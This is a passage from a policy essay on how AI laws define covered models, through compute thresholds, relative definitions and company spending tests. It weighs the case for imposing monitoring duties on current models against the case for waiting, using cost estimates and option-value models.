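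The projections count only publicly known "notable" models, and they count a model and its later versions as one. Epoch treats DeepSeek-R1 as part of DeepSeek-V3 because DeepSeek built R1 by training V3 further. The projections leave out few models near the frontier but many far behind it. In 2025 Epoch knew of at least 324 models that had probably passed 10^23, but only 156 were notable. By 2030, 10^26 may also be far behind the frontier, so the true number of models above it could be well over the projection.

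### Definitions that reach only the next model

Some early texts determined which models were covered by comparing them with other models, without a numerical threshold. In July 2023, OpenAI and other leading AI companies made voluntary commitments to the White House on testing, security and public reporting. OpenAI's *Moving AI governance forward* reproduces the commitments. Those that mention particular models apply only to models "overall more powerful than the current industry frontier", and the text lists GPT-4, Claude 2, PaLM 2, Titan and DALL-E 2 as examples of that frontier.

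Within days CNAS (2023), the Center for a New American Security, pointed out what followed from this wording. The commitments did not apply to any system as capable as GPT-4 or less capable. A company could keep its promise to test models and publish the results without doing either for anything it was selling that summer. (OpenAI had in fact already published its system card for GPT-4.)

The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body that Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded the same month, used a similar definition. Its founding announcement, Google's *Frontier Model Forum*, describes frontier models as ones that "exceed the capabilities currently present in the most advanced existing models". It opens membership to organisations that "develop and deploy" such models. Read literally, these criteria would exclude everyone, because a deployed model is itself an existing model and so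 cannot exceed the most advanced existing models. The founders presumably meant something looser, such as models that match or come close to the most advanced ones. If a statute used the same words, a court would have to decide what they meant.

Which models the definition covers depends on whether "current" refers to the date of signing, July 2023, or to the date someone reads the text. On the first reading, the definition works like a high compute threshold, and the duty begins with the next generation of models. On the second, the duty covers only models more powerful than any already released, so a company that released the second-best model each year would never have to test one. On either reading, a rival's model that only matched GPT-4 would not be covered, even if it carried the same dangers.

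A second version of the commitments, the White House's *Voluntary AI Commitments* (September 2023), changed the comparison to cover models more powerful than the most advanced one the same company had produced. A company behind the frontier would therefore have to test its next big model even if GPT-4 was stronger. Models already on sale were still not covered.

The EU's definition is also relative, but it includes the current leading models. Paul Weiss' *EU Commission Publishes Guidelines on General Purpose AI Obligations* quotes the wording, under which a model need only "match" the most advanced ones, so a model that catches up with the leading model also qualifies.

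The May 2024 draft of SB 1047 covered any model trained with more than 10^26 operations, and any model likely to perform as well as one trained with that much compute in 2024. Because the draft fixed the comparison year, the performance standard would not rise as models improved. *Legal Considerations for Defining “Frontier Model”*, an analysis from the Institute for Law & AI, explains that the sponsors wanted to cover later models that reached the same ability with less compute. California's Assembly removed the performance test after critics said the bill would stifle innovation.

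### Why a fixed line drifts

A fixed compute threshold eventually covers models that are no longer exceptional. In 2023 the EU's threshold captured models of GPT-4's class. By 2025 the largest known training run, for Grok 4, used about 5 × 10^26 FLOP, fifty times the EU's threshold. Ball and Ramakrishnan worry that regulators with few technical staff would spend their time on models that pose little unusual risk, and that smaller companies would face costs meant for the largest ones. The final version of SB 1047 tried to prevent this with a second condition, that the training compute must have cost more than $100 million. As chips got cheaper, more models above 10^26 FLOP would have fallen below that cost and no longer been covered.

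Developers find ways to build capable models that stay below the threshold. Better algorithms and data let them get the same performance from less computation. They can also use distillation, which trains a small model to imitate a large one. If a 30-billion-parameter model is trained on 10 trillion tokens of a larger model's output, the formula puts its training compute at 1.8 × 10^24 operations. That is well below the EU's threshold, although the small model may have much of the larger one's ability. New York's RAISE Act originally covered distilled models, but Maldonado reports that the legislature removed the provision in March 2026.

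Reasoning models pose a further problem because training thresholds don't count the computation a model does while people use it. OpenAI's o1, released in September 2024, works through a question before answering, and it does better on many tasks when it has more time. OpenAI also released o1-mini, a much smaller version that outperformed many frontier models at mathematics and coding. Epoch thinks that o1-mini and its successors o3-mini and o4-mini probably fall below even 10^25. Ball and Ramakrishnan add that a developer might run dozens or hundreds of such small models together, and that no one should assume the group is safer than one large model.

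OpenAI released its flagship model GPT-5 in August 2025. Each GPT model had needed roughly a hundred times as much computation as the one before, and on that trend GPT-5 would have required 10^27 FLOP. According to Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?*, it used less computation than GPT-4.5 in pretraining, the long first stage in which a model learns from text. This was because chips were scarce and OpenAI could get more from the same amount of computation by training the model to reason. If Epoch's rough estimate of 6.4 × 10^25 FLOP for GPT-4.5 is right, GPT-5's pretraining was also below the American threshold. Whether GPT-5's total training crossed the threshold would depend on how much computation OpenAI used after pretraining.

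Ball and Ramakrishnan report that training after pretraining once took about 1 percent of a model's training compute, and that by 2025 industry observers put the share at 10 to 20 percent. If pretraining takes 9 × 10^24 FLOP and later training is 1 percent of the total, the model stays under the EU's threshold. If later training is 20 percent, the total is 1.1 × 10^25 FLOP, and the provider has to monitor the model and report its incidents.

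Legislators also have to say which computation counts towards a threshold. When a company uses one model to write training data for another, they could count the computation that produced the data towards the new model or exclude it. They also have to decide whether to count computation lost when a training run crashes and restarts from an earlier point. A model that keeps learning after release might pass a threshold while customers are using it. Ball and Ramakrishnan list these cases and accept that a law could settle each of them, but they object that different states may settle them differently and that a company close to the threshold has a reason to favour whichever method keeps it below.

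How much this weakens a threshold depends on its purpose. A compute threshold should still catch most of the largest models because, as Ball and Ramakrishnan acknowledge, the most powerful models of the next few years will probably exceed any line that legislators draw today. It is much less reliable for catching small models with a dangerous skill. The underlying weakness, according to *Legal Considerations*, is that compute is a proxy for capability, which is itself a proxy for risk, so either step can introduce an error.

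### The biology model ESM3

ESM3 is a family of models that design proteins. A scientist gives the model part of a protein's sequence, structure or function, and it fills in the rest. The largest version has 98 billion parameters and is available only through the developer's service, which applies safety filters to requests. The smallest has 1.4 billion, and anyone can download it.

In *The Case for ESM3 as a General-Purpose AI Model with Systemic Risk*, Qureshi, Griffith and colleagues (2026) asked whether the AI Act's monitoring and safety duties apply to ESM3. They divided a biological attack into seven steps, from forming the intention to releasing the agent, and judged that ESM3 could make four of them easier. These judgements are, as they acknowledge, subjective, and rest on the model's documentation rather than laboratory evidence. They also cite researchers who doubt that today's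 biological tools add much real-world risk. But the Act's preamble lists weapons among the risks, so one might expect the Act to require someone to assess ESM3's risks.

ESM3 appears to fall outside the Act's systemic-risk rules for two reasons. First, the rules apply only to general-purpose models, which the European Commission identifies by training compute above 10^23 FLOP and an ability to generate language, or images or video from text. ESM3 generates proteins, and although the Commission says its test is not absolute, its guidelines give models of "physical systems" as an example of what is not general-purpose. Second, even if ESM3 counted as general-purpose, its training compute is well below the 10^25 FLOP threshold.

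One number in the paper is probably wrong, and correcting it widens the gap. Qureshi and colleagues give 1.07 × 10^24 FLOP for the smallest version, which has 1.4 billion parameters and was trained on 771 billion tokens. The formula gives about 6.5 × 10^21 for that size, less than a hundredth as much. The published figure more likely belongs to the 98-billion-parameter version. If so, the smallest version, which anyone can download, also falls below the 10^23 mark for general-purpose models, although the paper says it exceeds it. It would also fall below the 2023 executive order's lower threshold for models trained mainly on biological sequences, which was 10^23 too. That threshold would have covered the version behind the safety filter but not the downloadable version, which has no filter.

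Qureshi and colleagues suggest several remedies. The Commission could read "general-purpose" broadly enough to include a model with many uses inside one science, and then designate ESM3 by decision as a model with systemic risk. It could drop the language test from its guidelines, which it can do alone because they are not binding. Legislators could amend the Act so that a model can be classified as posing systemic risk without being general-purpose, but that would take years. The EU could also add biological models to its export controls, although these would do little about misuse inside the Union. Qureshi and colleagues consider designation the easiest short-term step and would also like the Commission to revise the guidelines.

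### Alternatives to a fixed compute line

Under Article 51(1)(b) of the EU's AI Act, the Commission can designate a general-purpose model as posing systemic risk even if the model falls below the compute threshold. It can do so on its own initiative or after an alert from its scientific panel. It weighs criteria in an annex to the Act, including the model's size, data, test results and types of input, such as biological sequences. The Commission can therefore consider a small reasoning model's abilities, which the 6ND estimate of training compute cannot measure.

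Many people would like capability to be the main test everywhere. In 2026, OpenAI called for mandatory, "capability-based" national rules in the United States. Maldonado wants Congress to have the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, a federal body, write and update a definition based on the relevant capabilities.

Ball and Ramakrishnan make a strong case against covering models only once they are found to have dangerous abilities. If a company takes on legal duties only when it finds such an ability, it has a reason not to look. Dangerous abilities may also emerge during training, when they are hardest to measure. And a monitoring law exists largely to find out which models are dangerous, so it makes little sense to apply it only after that is known. This objection is weaker where a compute threshold already covers the largest models and officials use capability only to add others, as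 the EU can.

In the EU, crossing 10^25 creates a presumption that a model is covered, which the provider can rebut by showing that the model is less capable than the most advanced ones. This suits an old or inefficient model that used a lot of computation to little effect. The provider has to produce the evidence, which is reasonable because it has the test results. However, rebuttal doesn't address capable models below the threshold, since no provider will volunteer to have its model covered.

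Article 51(3) lets the Commission change the threshold as algorithms and hardware improve. This is faster than amending a statute, but each change can correct only one kind of error. Raising the threshold to exclude models that are no longer at the frontier also excludes efficient new ones, while lowering it to include those brings in many models of no special concern. The power to update the threshold works best together with designation and rebuttal, which deal with models one by one.

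User numbers measure how widely a model is used, which compute does not. The Act's criteria include a model's business users and registered end-users, and Bommasani and colleagues had wanted demonstrated market impact to be the main test. For discrimination, or for an economy's dependence on one supplier, the number of people affected matters more than the size of the training run. But a model has no users until its provider releases it, and a single criminal seeking help with a weapon is then enough to do harm. User numbers also miss people who download a model and run it privately, and models that a company keeps for its own research.

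Ball and Ramakrishnan would regulate the company instead of the model. Their sample statute covers any developer that spent more than $1 billion on AI research and development in the past calendar year, or plans to in the current one. They say the figure is only an illustration, and that legislators could choose another amount or count only spending on compute. The rules can then apply to everything a covered company does, including small reasoning models, systems it uses only internally, and the security of its trade secrets. A company could not escape the rules by splitting one big model into many small ones. Its spending also changes more slowly than its models do, so legislators would have to revise the figure less often than a threshold based on models.

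Such a rule would apply to current models immediately. Ball and Ramakrishnan count five to ten companies at the American frontier, with costs of hundreds of millions or billions of dollars, and the rule would cover the largest of them whether or not their latest model had passed 10^26 operations. California's SB 53 partly follows this approach by using a revenue test for its heavier duties, but a company must first have begun to train a model above the compute threshold.

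A spending test would leave gaps too. A specialist biology company would probably spend far less than $1 billion a year, so ESM3 would again not be covered. The test would also miss a small laboratory that found a much cheaper way to build a powerful model. A legislature that chose company-based rules would still need some power to designate a single model, and someone would have to notice the model before that power could be used.

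## Reasons to place duties on current models

A threshold determines which models a duty covers, but legislators still need a reason to cover models already in use. Supporters of immediate duties have offered several reasons. Some would justify much more than monitoring, and others apply only to certain models.

### Risks in models already on sale

Two days after the EU's political deal on the AI Act of 8 December 2023, the law professor Philipp Hacker (2023), in *Statement on the AI Act Trilogue Results*, objected that the Act's systemic-risk rules covered too few models. He argued that models at about 10^24 FLOP, such as GPT-3.5, Claude and Bard, already carried systemic risks, that companies would not deal with those risks properly unless the law made them, and that the rules would cost little. He concluded that the Commission should lower the threshold from 10^25 to 10^24 FLOP. The Future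 Society's *EU AI Act Compliance Analysis* (2023), a memo on which Hacker relied, lists two commercial models above 10^25, one of them unconfirmed, and eight between 10^24 and 10^25, so the change would have covered about five times as many models.

His evidence was thin for such a large claim. He cited unnamed experiments in which foundation models produced hate speech and other illegal output, and unnamed studies showing that people who download a model can easily remove its safeguards. On malware and on biological or chemical terrorism, he wrote only that smaller models "may pose significant risks". He cited no test of whether GPT-3.5 would let a criminal do anything that a search engine would not.

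Five months earlier, however, *Frontier AI Regulation* (Anderljung, Barnhart and colleagues, 2023) had said that the models then in use posed risks but did "not yet appear" to have capabilities that severely threatened public safety. The disagreement is partly about which harms count. Hacker included hate speech and bad medical advice, whereas Anderljung and colleagues had in mind abilities such as helping a non-expert make a new biological weapon.

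The Act's final definition also counts against Hacker's argument, because it ties systemic risk to the most advanced models, and GPT-3.5 was well behind GPT-4. Hacker and colleagues criticise that definition and warn that a compute threshold may miss a small system embedded in critical infrastructure and catch a large one that few institutions depend on. That is a reason to consider how people use a model, as lowering the threshold would address only part of the problem.

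The evidence from 2025 and 2026 is stronger, but it concerns newer models. Anthropic has restricted access to its Mythos model, and Mondaq's *New Era of Compliance in the EU for Large General Purpose AI* suggests that other providers may soon have to hold back their most advanced systems until they have evaluated them. Providers lose sales when they hold back a model, so their caution is some evidence of risk. Hacker and colleagues point to xAI's chatbot Grok, which produced large numbers of intimate images of people without their consent on the social network X.

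These cases support duties on today's leading models, which the EU's rules already cover, but they do not show that Hacker was right about GPT-3.5. A better reason to lower the threshold is that small models such as OpenAI's o1-mini now rival much larger ones on some tasks. A model trained with 10^24 FLOP in 2026 may therefore deserve attention that GPT-3.5 did not.

Besides monitoring, Hacker called for compulsory adversarial testing of all foundation models. He also recommended a ban on open release for capable models at around 10^23 FLOP, a hundredth of the EU's threshold. Such a ban would need far better evidence than he offered.

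### Fixing a fault at the source

Hacker's other argument comes from the economics of accident law. The law should place a duty on whoever can prevent the harm most cheaply, known as the least-cost avoider. One provider supplies a model to many companies, and a fault in the model may carry over to every product built on it. The provider can correct the fault once, while its customers would each have to correct it themselves, so the duty should fall on the provider.

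Suppose a model gives dangerous advice about drug doses. The provider could retrain and retest it for €2 million. If 1,000 companies each built a filter for €10,000 instead, they would spend €10 million between them. With only 100 customers, however, the filters would cost €1 million, and it would be cheaper to leave the problem to the customers. The provider is the least-cost avoider only if

P < n × d

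where P is the cost of its repair, n the number of companies using the model and d what each would spend on its own repair. Training compute does not appear in the formula. The argument therefore applies to a current model as soon as enough companies build on it, and it supports duties based on how widely they use it. Open Future's *The EU should not trust AI companies to self-regulate* (2023) proposed something close to this, with basic duties for all foundation models and heavier ones for models that well-resourced companies deploy at scale.

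Customers may also be unable to make the repair at all. *A law for foundation models*, a 2023 article on the OECD's AI website, describes how the Commission's original proposal for the AI Act would have made a company that turned a foundation model into a commercial product responsible for faults in training data it could not inspect, while the model's provider escaped responsibility. The company could have been fined up to 4 percent of its worldwide turnover.

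Many faults exist only in particular uses. A frank description of an overdose may help a toxicologist and endanger a teenager, and a provider that removes it from the model removes it for both. Teichmann (2026), in *General-Purpose AI under the EU AI Act*, assigns duties partly according to who controls a danger and who can foresee it. Developers control the training data and built-in safeguards, while deployers control who uses the system, for what purpose and with what human checks. According to *Distinguishing Task-Specific and General-Purpose AI in Regulation* (2025), downstream uses can also change the product itself, so the model a customer uses may differ from the one its provider tested.

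Repairs may be expensive for the provider too. *The risks of risk-based AI regulation* (Kretschmer et al., 2023) points out that retraining a large model is costly, and that a company may lose money on it even when society would gain. This weakens Hacker's claim about cost, but it also explains why a provider might leave a known fault alone unless the law required it to act.

The economic theory allows legislators to place duties on more than one party. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) draws on Steven Shavell's 1987 work to explain that when several parties can each reduce a harm, any party the law exempts will tend to invest too little in prevention. *Regulating autonomous and agentic AI* (2026) observes that a customer knows its own purpose best but may not know the model's weaknesses, so the provider and the customer each need information from the other. The least-cost-avoider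 argument is therefore a good reason to give providers duties, but not to relieve deployers of theirs.

The AI Act divides the work this way, but *Regulating AI Agents* (2026) describes a gap. If a customer adapts a general-purpose system for a high-risk use, the original provider must help the customer comply with the Act. The provider has no such duty if it has "clearly specified" that nobody should adapt the system for high-risk uses. A provider could therefore leave its customers to deal with the same fault separately by adding a sentence to its terms.

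### Capabilities that appear late and spread quickly

Anderljung and colleagues were 24 authors from universities, think tanks, law firms and AI companies, including OpenAI and Google DeepMind. Their case for regulating frontier models runs as follows:

1. A model can have a dangerous ability that its developer neither expected nor noticed.
2. Once the model is in use, safeguards cannot reliably stop people from misusing that ability.
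3. The ability can soon spread to criminals and hostile governments through open release, theft or imitation.
4. Regulators therefore have to be involved during development and after release, before anyone has shown that a particular model is dangerous.

For the first premise, they note that a model's overall error rate tends to fall smoothly as training compute grows, but particular skills have improved suddenly, such as unscrambling words, answering questions in Farsi and modular arithmetic, in which numbers wrap round as on a clock. A model can also improve after release without its developer changing it. Users found that large language models solve problems better when told to reason step by step, and that a calculator or search engine extends what they can do. Years after OpenAI first deployed GPT-3, a user discovered a nonsense word that made the model malfunction.

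The evidence on how AI capabilities spread comes from individual cases. In February 2023 Meta offered researchers access to the weights of its LLaMA model, and within a week people had posted them on public websites. About seven months after OpenAI announced GPT-3, DeepMind had developed Gopher, which outperformed it on many tests. An independent group took about two years to reproduce AlphaFold 2, DeepMind's system for predicting protein structures. Anderljung and colleagues note that these cases may not be typical and that some were harmless. They also mention Alpaca, a Stanford imitation of ChatGPT that cost less than $600, but add that later research suggests this kind of imitation does not match the larger model's abilities.

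Some researchers doubt that abilities really emerge suddenly. *A law for foundation models* mentions studies in which apparent jumps disappeared under different measures or better statistics. It is easy to see how this could happen. Suppose a task has ten steps and a model must get all of them right. If its chance of success on each step is p, and the steps are independent, it completes the task with probability p^10:

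| Success on each step | Success on the whole task |
|---|---|
| 50% | 0.1% |
| 70% | 2.8% |
| 90% | 35% |

When a model improves steadily, a tester who records only completed tasks may see almost no progress and then a leap. Scoring each step could have revealed the improvement earlier. If this is generally true, legislators have less reason to fear sudden jumps in capability, but they still need someone to score the steps. Whether capabilities emerge suddenly or steadily, users can also improve a model after its release.

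This argument is harder to use for duties on current models, because Anderljung and colleagues aimed most of their proposals at the next generation. They thought that requiring licences for the models of 2023 might impose excessive burdens, suggested that an initial exemption for models below 10^26 FLOP could be appropriate, and warned that premature rules could lock in bad practice. But they also wrote that governments could consider "increasing regulatory visibility today" through measures such as disclosure and reporting, which could help with harms from existing systems. They therefore supported something close to a monitoring duty for the models of their time, but not a licence.

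The premise about spread gives the least support to monitoring. If nobody can recall a copied model, the best time to act is before release, which favours testing and sometimes restriction over monitoring. Monitoring is more useful for a model that stays on its provider's servers. Anderljung and colleagues suggest that the developer of such a model could repeat a light risk assessment every three months or so, and keep the ability to withdraw a version quickly. Once developers release the weights, monitoring is mainly useful as a warning about the next model.

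### Records and regulators

To know whether next year's models are more dangerous, a regulator needs comparable records from this year, and nobody can collect them afterwards. Officials also need practice before they can judge a provider's evidence. On this view, duties should begin while the models are still fairly safe, so that regulators have the records and the skill when they matter more.

Suppose providers report 60 serious incidents in one year and 120 the next, while the number of users rises from 100 million to 300 million. The number of incidents has doubled, but the rate has fallen from 0.6 to 0.4 per million users. A regulator that began collecting data in the second year could not detect this change, and one that counted incidents but not users would wrongly conclude that the problem was getting worse.

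*From Principles to Rules* (Schuett, Anderljung and colleagues, 2024) describes how officials might learn to regulate frontier AI. Legislators would begin with broad principles, such as a requirement that frontier systems be safe and secure, while regulators and outside experts closely oversee how developers apply them. Governments would "urgently build up regulatory capacity" in the meantime, and the rules would probably become more specific over time. The plan assumes that developers are best placed to invent safety practices but have incentives that differ from the public interest, and that officials can judge a company's practices better than they can write detailed rules. Officials would have no practices to judge if no model were subject to a duty.

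Open Future draws the same lesson from social networks, which the EU regulated through the Digital Services Act only after a decade of growth. It argues that another dominant technology must not take shape "out of society's sight". The comparison is plausible, but Open Future offers no evidence that earlier disclosure would have changed how social networks developed.

Governments could learn a good deal without imposing legal duties. Anderljung and colleagues mention voluntary disclosure, public funding for research on testing, and support for independent auditors. Open Future replies that even rich companies will probably avoid the costs of transparency unless the law requires it. Its evidence is one phrase in a paper co-written by a former OpenAI board member, which described spending on more interpretable models as "reducible costs". That is weak support for a claim about a whole industry.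 A stronger argument is that companies can choose what to report voluntarily, so a regulator cannot tell whether a company that reports nothing had nothing to report.

Old records may also be a poor guide to new models. Conversations with the chatbots of 2023 are of little use for understanding agents that work alone for hours. Officials' experience should carry over better than the data, since they will still need reporting channels, agreed definitions and people who can question a provider's engineers. But governments have to pay for those people. Hacker and colleagues report that some scholars fear "risk theatre", in which systemic-risk duties give an appearance of control while the real risks remain uncertain. Reporting duties would have this effect if the office receiving the reports had nobody to read them.

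### The speed of law

Legislation takes years, and models change a great deal in that time. If legislators start work only once there is clear evidence that models are dangerous, the duty will take effect years later, when models are even more capable.

The EU's AI Act illustrates how long duties can take to apply after lawmakers agree on them. Its duties on general-purpose models took effect in August 2025 (Steptoe, *EU AI Act Obligations for GPAI Models Now Applicable*), about 20 months after the political deal. The Commission's power to fine providers up to 3 percent of their worldwide turnover took effect in August 2026, about 32 months after the deal.

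METR, a research organisation that tests AI models, offers a measure of how far models moved over roughly the same period. Its "time horizon" is the length of task that a model completes half the time, measured by how long a skilled person would need. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (January 2026) puts GPT-4, released in March 2023, at about 3.5 minutes. In *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* (May 2026), METR gives at least 16 hours, or 960 minutes, for Claude Mythos Preview, the top model it had measured by then:

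960 / 3.5 ≈ 270

The two values come from different versions of the measure. METR corrected its method in March 2026, which lowered some recent results by up to a fifth. The longer value is only a minimum, because METR considers its current tasks unreliable beyond 16 hours.

The comparison covers about 38 months, longer than either legal delay. At a steady rate, the horizon would grow by a factor of about 270^(m/38) over m months. That gives a factor of 19 over the 20 months before the duty applied, and about 110 over the 32 months before the Commission could issue fines. These figures are rough, but even the lower one means that the rules first applied to models very different from those the negotiators knew.

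A longer time horizon does not mean that a model is proportionally more dangerous. A model that can work for 16 hours might use that time to do accounts or to carry out a cyberattack, and METR's figure would be the same in either case.

A more serious difficulty is that slow legislation is a reason to pass a law early, which is different from applying it to current models. A legislature could enact the duty now with a threshold above every existing model, so that it would be ready when a stronger one appeared. That would avoid the legislative delay, but companies and officials would still need time to set up logs, forms and teams, and they may put off much of that work until a model is covered. This approach would also depend on a forecast of when a model will cross the threshold, and the forecast based on the trend for 10^26 FLOP was wrong by about a year.

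Early laws can also become outdated. Schuett and colleagues warn that this can happen quickly when rules are specific, and that such rules can encourage companies to tick boxes. The problem is smaller when a statute sets out general duties and leaves the details to a document that officials can revise more easily, as the AI Act does with the Code of Practice.

### What compliance would cost

Hacker put the cost of complying with sensible rules at roughly 1 percent of total development costs, even for models trained with 10^24 FLOP. He took the figure from a memo The Future Society published the same month. The Future Society had estimated the cost of complying with Article 28b, the European Parliament's proposed duties for foundation models. It chose those duties because they were the heaviest then under negotiation.

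For a model at 10^24 FLOP, the estimate has three parts. A team of five works for three months on internal evaluations, at San Francisco salaries, for €362,500. External evaluators cost about €101,000, including an allowance for a 10 percent chance of failing the first time. Technical documentation and a quality management system cost €360,000, a figure based on the Commission's estimates for high-risk AI systems. Together these come to about €824,000. For larger models, The Future Society assumed longer evaluations and more frequent failures, but the total rises much more slowly than the cost of building the model:

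| Training compute | Compliance cost | Total investment | Compliance as a share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10^24 FLOP | €0.82 million | €61 million | 1.34% |
| 10^25 FLOP | €0.98 million | €234 million | 0.42% |
| GPT-4, about 2.1 × 10^25 FLOP | €1.03 million | €457 million | 0.22% |
| 10^26 FLOP | €1.41 million | €1,993 million | 0.07% |

The shares are small partly because The Future Society counted the full price of buying the chips, about 25,000 of them for GPT-4, although a company can use the same chips to train its next model. It argued that frontier developers often had to buy chips because cloud companies could not supply enough. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) cites an Epoch AI estimate that GPT-4's training run alone cost $41 million. The same compliance work would cost about 2.7 percent of that amount.

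Staff costs affect the estimate even more for smaller models. The Future Society assumed staff costs of €41 million a year for every model, half of what OpenAI spent on its employees in 2022. That is about two thirds of the total investment for a model at 10^24 FLOP. If a company spent only €5 million on staff and the other figures stayed the same, compliance would take up about 3.3 percent of its total investment. The estimate is therefore least reliable at 10^24 FLOP, the level to which Hacker wanted to lower the threshold.

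A larger omission is the cost of monitoring itself. The memo covers evaluations and paperwork, most of it before release, but not the staff who would read logs, look for incidents and report them. Those staff costs continue for as long as the model is on sale, and they depend more on the number of users than on training compute. Ten people at the memo's lower salary figure of €200,000 would cost €2 million a year, about twice its entire estimate for GPT-4. A leading AI company could easily afford that, but a small one might not be able to.

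Later papers quote higher figures, but these are not estimates of what a monitoring duty would cost the provider of a frontier model. *Red Teaming AI Policy* (2025) gives costs of up to €400,000, or as much as 17 percent of development costs, for some AI projects under the Act. *Computational Compliance for AI Regulation* (2026) traces the 17 percent to a 2021 study, published two years before Parliament proposed duties for foundation models.

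*A law for foundation models* supports duties on providers, but its main objection to them is also the cost to small companies. It warns that giving every provider the same obligations would strengthen OpenAI, Google DeepMind and the other leaders, which can afford lawyers and already have the expertise. It therefore proposes limiting the duties to the most capable models and letting the Commission revise the list as the market changes.

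## Reasons to wait for more capable models

Some opponents of an immediate duty accept that AI may become dangerous. They object that legislatures know least about a technology when they write the first rules for it, and that those rules may be hard to undo.

### Collingridge's dilemma

In 1980 the British scholar David Collingridge argued that governments can change the course of any new technology while it is young, but know too little about its harms then to justify intervening. Once the harms are plain, companies and customers depend on the technology, and control "has become costly and slow".

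Collingridge's dilemma can be used to argue for deferring AI rules, because little is known about a technology early on, or for adopting them now, because control is lost later. Collingridge himself did not recommend waiting. *Collingridge and the dilemma of control* (Genus and Stirling, 2018) finds that writers often cite his dilemma and neglect his remedies. He wanted governments to keep several technical options open and to prefer decisions with a low "control cost" (the cost of correcting a mistake). He also wanted scrutiny of a technology to continue after it was established. By his standard, a monitoring duty is a good early measure if legislators can change or repeal it easily.

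*Social Control of Technological Risks*, a law review article on four decades of environmental and safety regulation, concludes that the dilemma is real but that governments have often managed it. They did well when a new product caused harm in a familiar way. For example, the chemistry of a new engine's exhaust is easy to understand even if the engine itself is not. Regulators let millions of dirty cars onto the roads before they acted, but then largely caught up. Governments also did well with nuclear power and aviation, where a limited number of competent operators could build in several layers of protection.

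That history gives some support to waiting, but according to the article, late regulation succeeds only if the early damage is not sudden or irreversible. The article also lists "diffuse, expansive, and weakly defined technological capabilities" among the risks that governments have found hardest to manage. That description fits general-purpose AI better than it fits cars.

### The option value of waiting

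When a decision is hard to reverse and better information is coming, keeping the choice open can have a benefit, which economists call option value. *Pilot Early, Commit Late* (2026), a model of how companies adopt AI, gives the standard result that a firm that cannot recover its investment should generally require more than a bare expected profit before it commits. A legislature that cannot easily repeal a rule has a similar reason to require more than a bare expected benefit before passing it.

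A simple model shows how much more. Suppose a government can impose monitoring today or wait two years. Leaving option value aside for the moment, imposing it today is worthwhile if

c < p × r × L

where c is the cost of monitoring during the wait, p the chance of serious harm in that time, r the share of the harm that monitoring would prevent, and L the loss if the harm occurs. All the figures that follow are illustrative. If c is €10 million, r is 10 percent and L is €10 billion, monitoring would save €1 billion in the event of harm, so it breaks even when p is 1 percent. If the chance of harm is lower than that, the government should wait.

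An early rule may also be badly designed and hard to repeal. Companies might build expensive logs that record the wrong things, and officials might keep collecting them because nobody wants to reopen the statute. If this lock-in costs €20 million on average, the total cost rises to €30 million and the break-even chance to 3 percent.

Monitoring also produces information, which reduces its net cost. With k for the cost of lock-in and V for the value of the information, the break-even chance becomes

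p* = (c + k − V) / (r × L)

Information is valuable only if it changes a decision. Suppose that after two years the government must decide on a stricter safety rule. The rule would cost €100 million and would prevent €300 million of harm if the next generation of models is dangerous, which has a 20 percent chance. Without further evidence, the expected benefit is €60 million, so the government would reject the rule. If monitoring revealed the truth, the government would adopt the rule only when it was needed, and would gain on average

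20% × (€300 million − €100 million) = €40 million

Real monitoring would be less reliable. If it revealed the danger half the time and never raised a false alarm, it would be worth €20 million. If journalists and academics would have discovered half of those cases anyway, its value would fall to €10 million.

| Assumptions | Break-even chance of serious harm |
|---|---|
| Monitoring costs €10 million, with no lock-in and no useful information | 1% |
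| The same, with €20 million for lock-in | 3% |
| With lock-in, and information worth €10 million | 2% |
| With lock-in, and information worth €20 million | 1% |
| With lock-in, and information worth €40 million | None: monitoring pays even if no harm occurs during the wait |
| With lock-in and no useful information, but monitoring prevents only 1% of the harm | 30% |

The case for waiting is strongest in the last row, which could describe a government without the staff to read the reports. Such a government might do better to hire staff before it requires the reports.

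Princeton researchers Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor reject this kind of calculation in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology*. An insurer can estimate the chance of a car crash from past crashes, but nobody has a comparable record of AI catastrophes or a precise model of how one would happen. Forecasters therefore rely on personal judgement, and their estimates often differ by orders of magnitude. With the figures above, a forecaster who put p at 0.1 percent would expect monitoring to save €1 million and would wait, while one who put it at 10 percent would expect it to save €100 million and would act. The calculation is more useful for showing what each side has to believe than for settling who is right.

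Narayanan and Kapoor also distinguish between kinds of uncertainty. In early 2025 astronomers gave the asteroid YR4 about a 2 percent chance of hitting the Earth in 2032, and further measurements then settled the question. They think the risk of a catastrophically misaligned AI, one that pursues goals its makers did not intend, is similar in that it may turn out to be zero and research could show this. If they are right, information is very valuable, and the dispute is over whether it will emerge on its own or someone has to collect it.

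*Technology Speed Limits* (Koh and Sanguanmoo, 2026) assumes that a company learns about a technology's dangers both by expanding its use and by letting time pass. Expansion may spread a harmful technology that nobody can withdraw, while delay postpones the benefits. The paper shows that a regulator who is unsure how the company learns, or what the company wants, gets the best worst-case result from an "adaptive speed limit". This is a cap on how far the company may expand in each period, which the regulator adjusts as it learns more. *Regulating Transformative Technologies* (Acemoglu and Lensman, 2024) likewise finds that society should adopt a technology gradually when it can learn about the risks over time.

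These results do little to support delaying the rules while AI spreads. In Koh and Sanguanmoo's model, the technology is irreversible, so option value is a reason to slow it down. Option value would be a reason to delay a law only if the law were harder to undo than the technology. That may be true of a rigid statute and a chatbot on its provider's servers, but it seems unlikely for a reporting requirement and a model that thousands of people have downloaded. The speed limit also depends on what the regulator knows, so a regulator that collects no information has little basis for adjusting it.

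The case for waiting also depends on how fast the danger grows. In climate policy, according to *Deep Learning for Solving and Estimating Dynamic Models in Economics and Finance* (2026), waiting can be best when scientists learn quickly and the climate changes slowly, but early action is better when they learn slowly and a tipping point may be near. The parallel with AI is loose, but the growth in METR's time horizons suggests that capabilities are changing quickly, and knowledge of the risks has grown more slowly.

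*Pilot Early, Commit Late* includes a third choice between full commitment and waiting, which is to run a pilot. A pilot costs a company a limited amount, teaches it how the technology works in its own business, and leaves the larger decision for later. A company that waits spends nothing but doesn't learn about its own use. A monitoring duty could serve as a government's pilot. However, the paper repeats a warning from earlier research that a staged decision is a true option only if the possible loss is limited and there is a meaningful decision to make later. A reporting law with no review date and no plan for using the reports would fail that test.

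### Rules that measure the wrong thing

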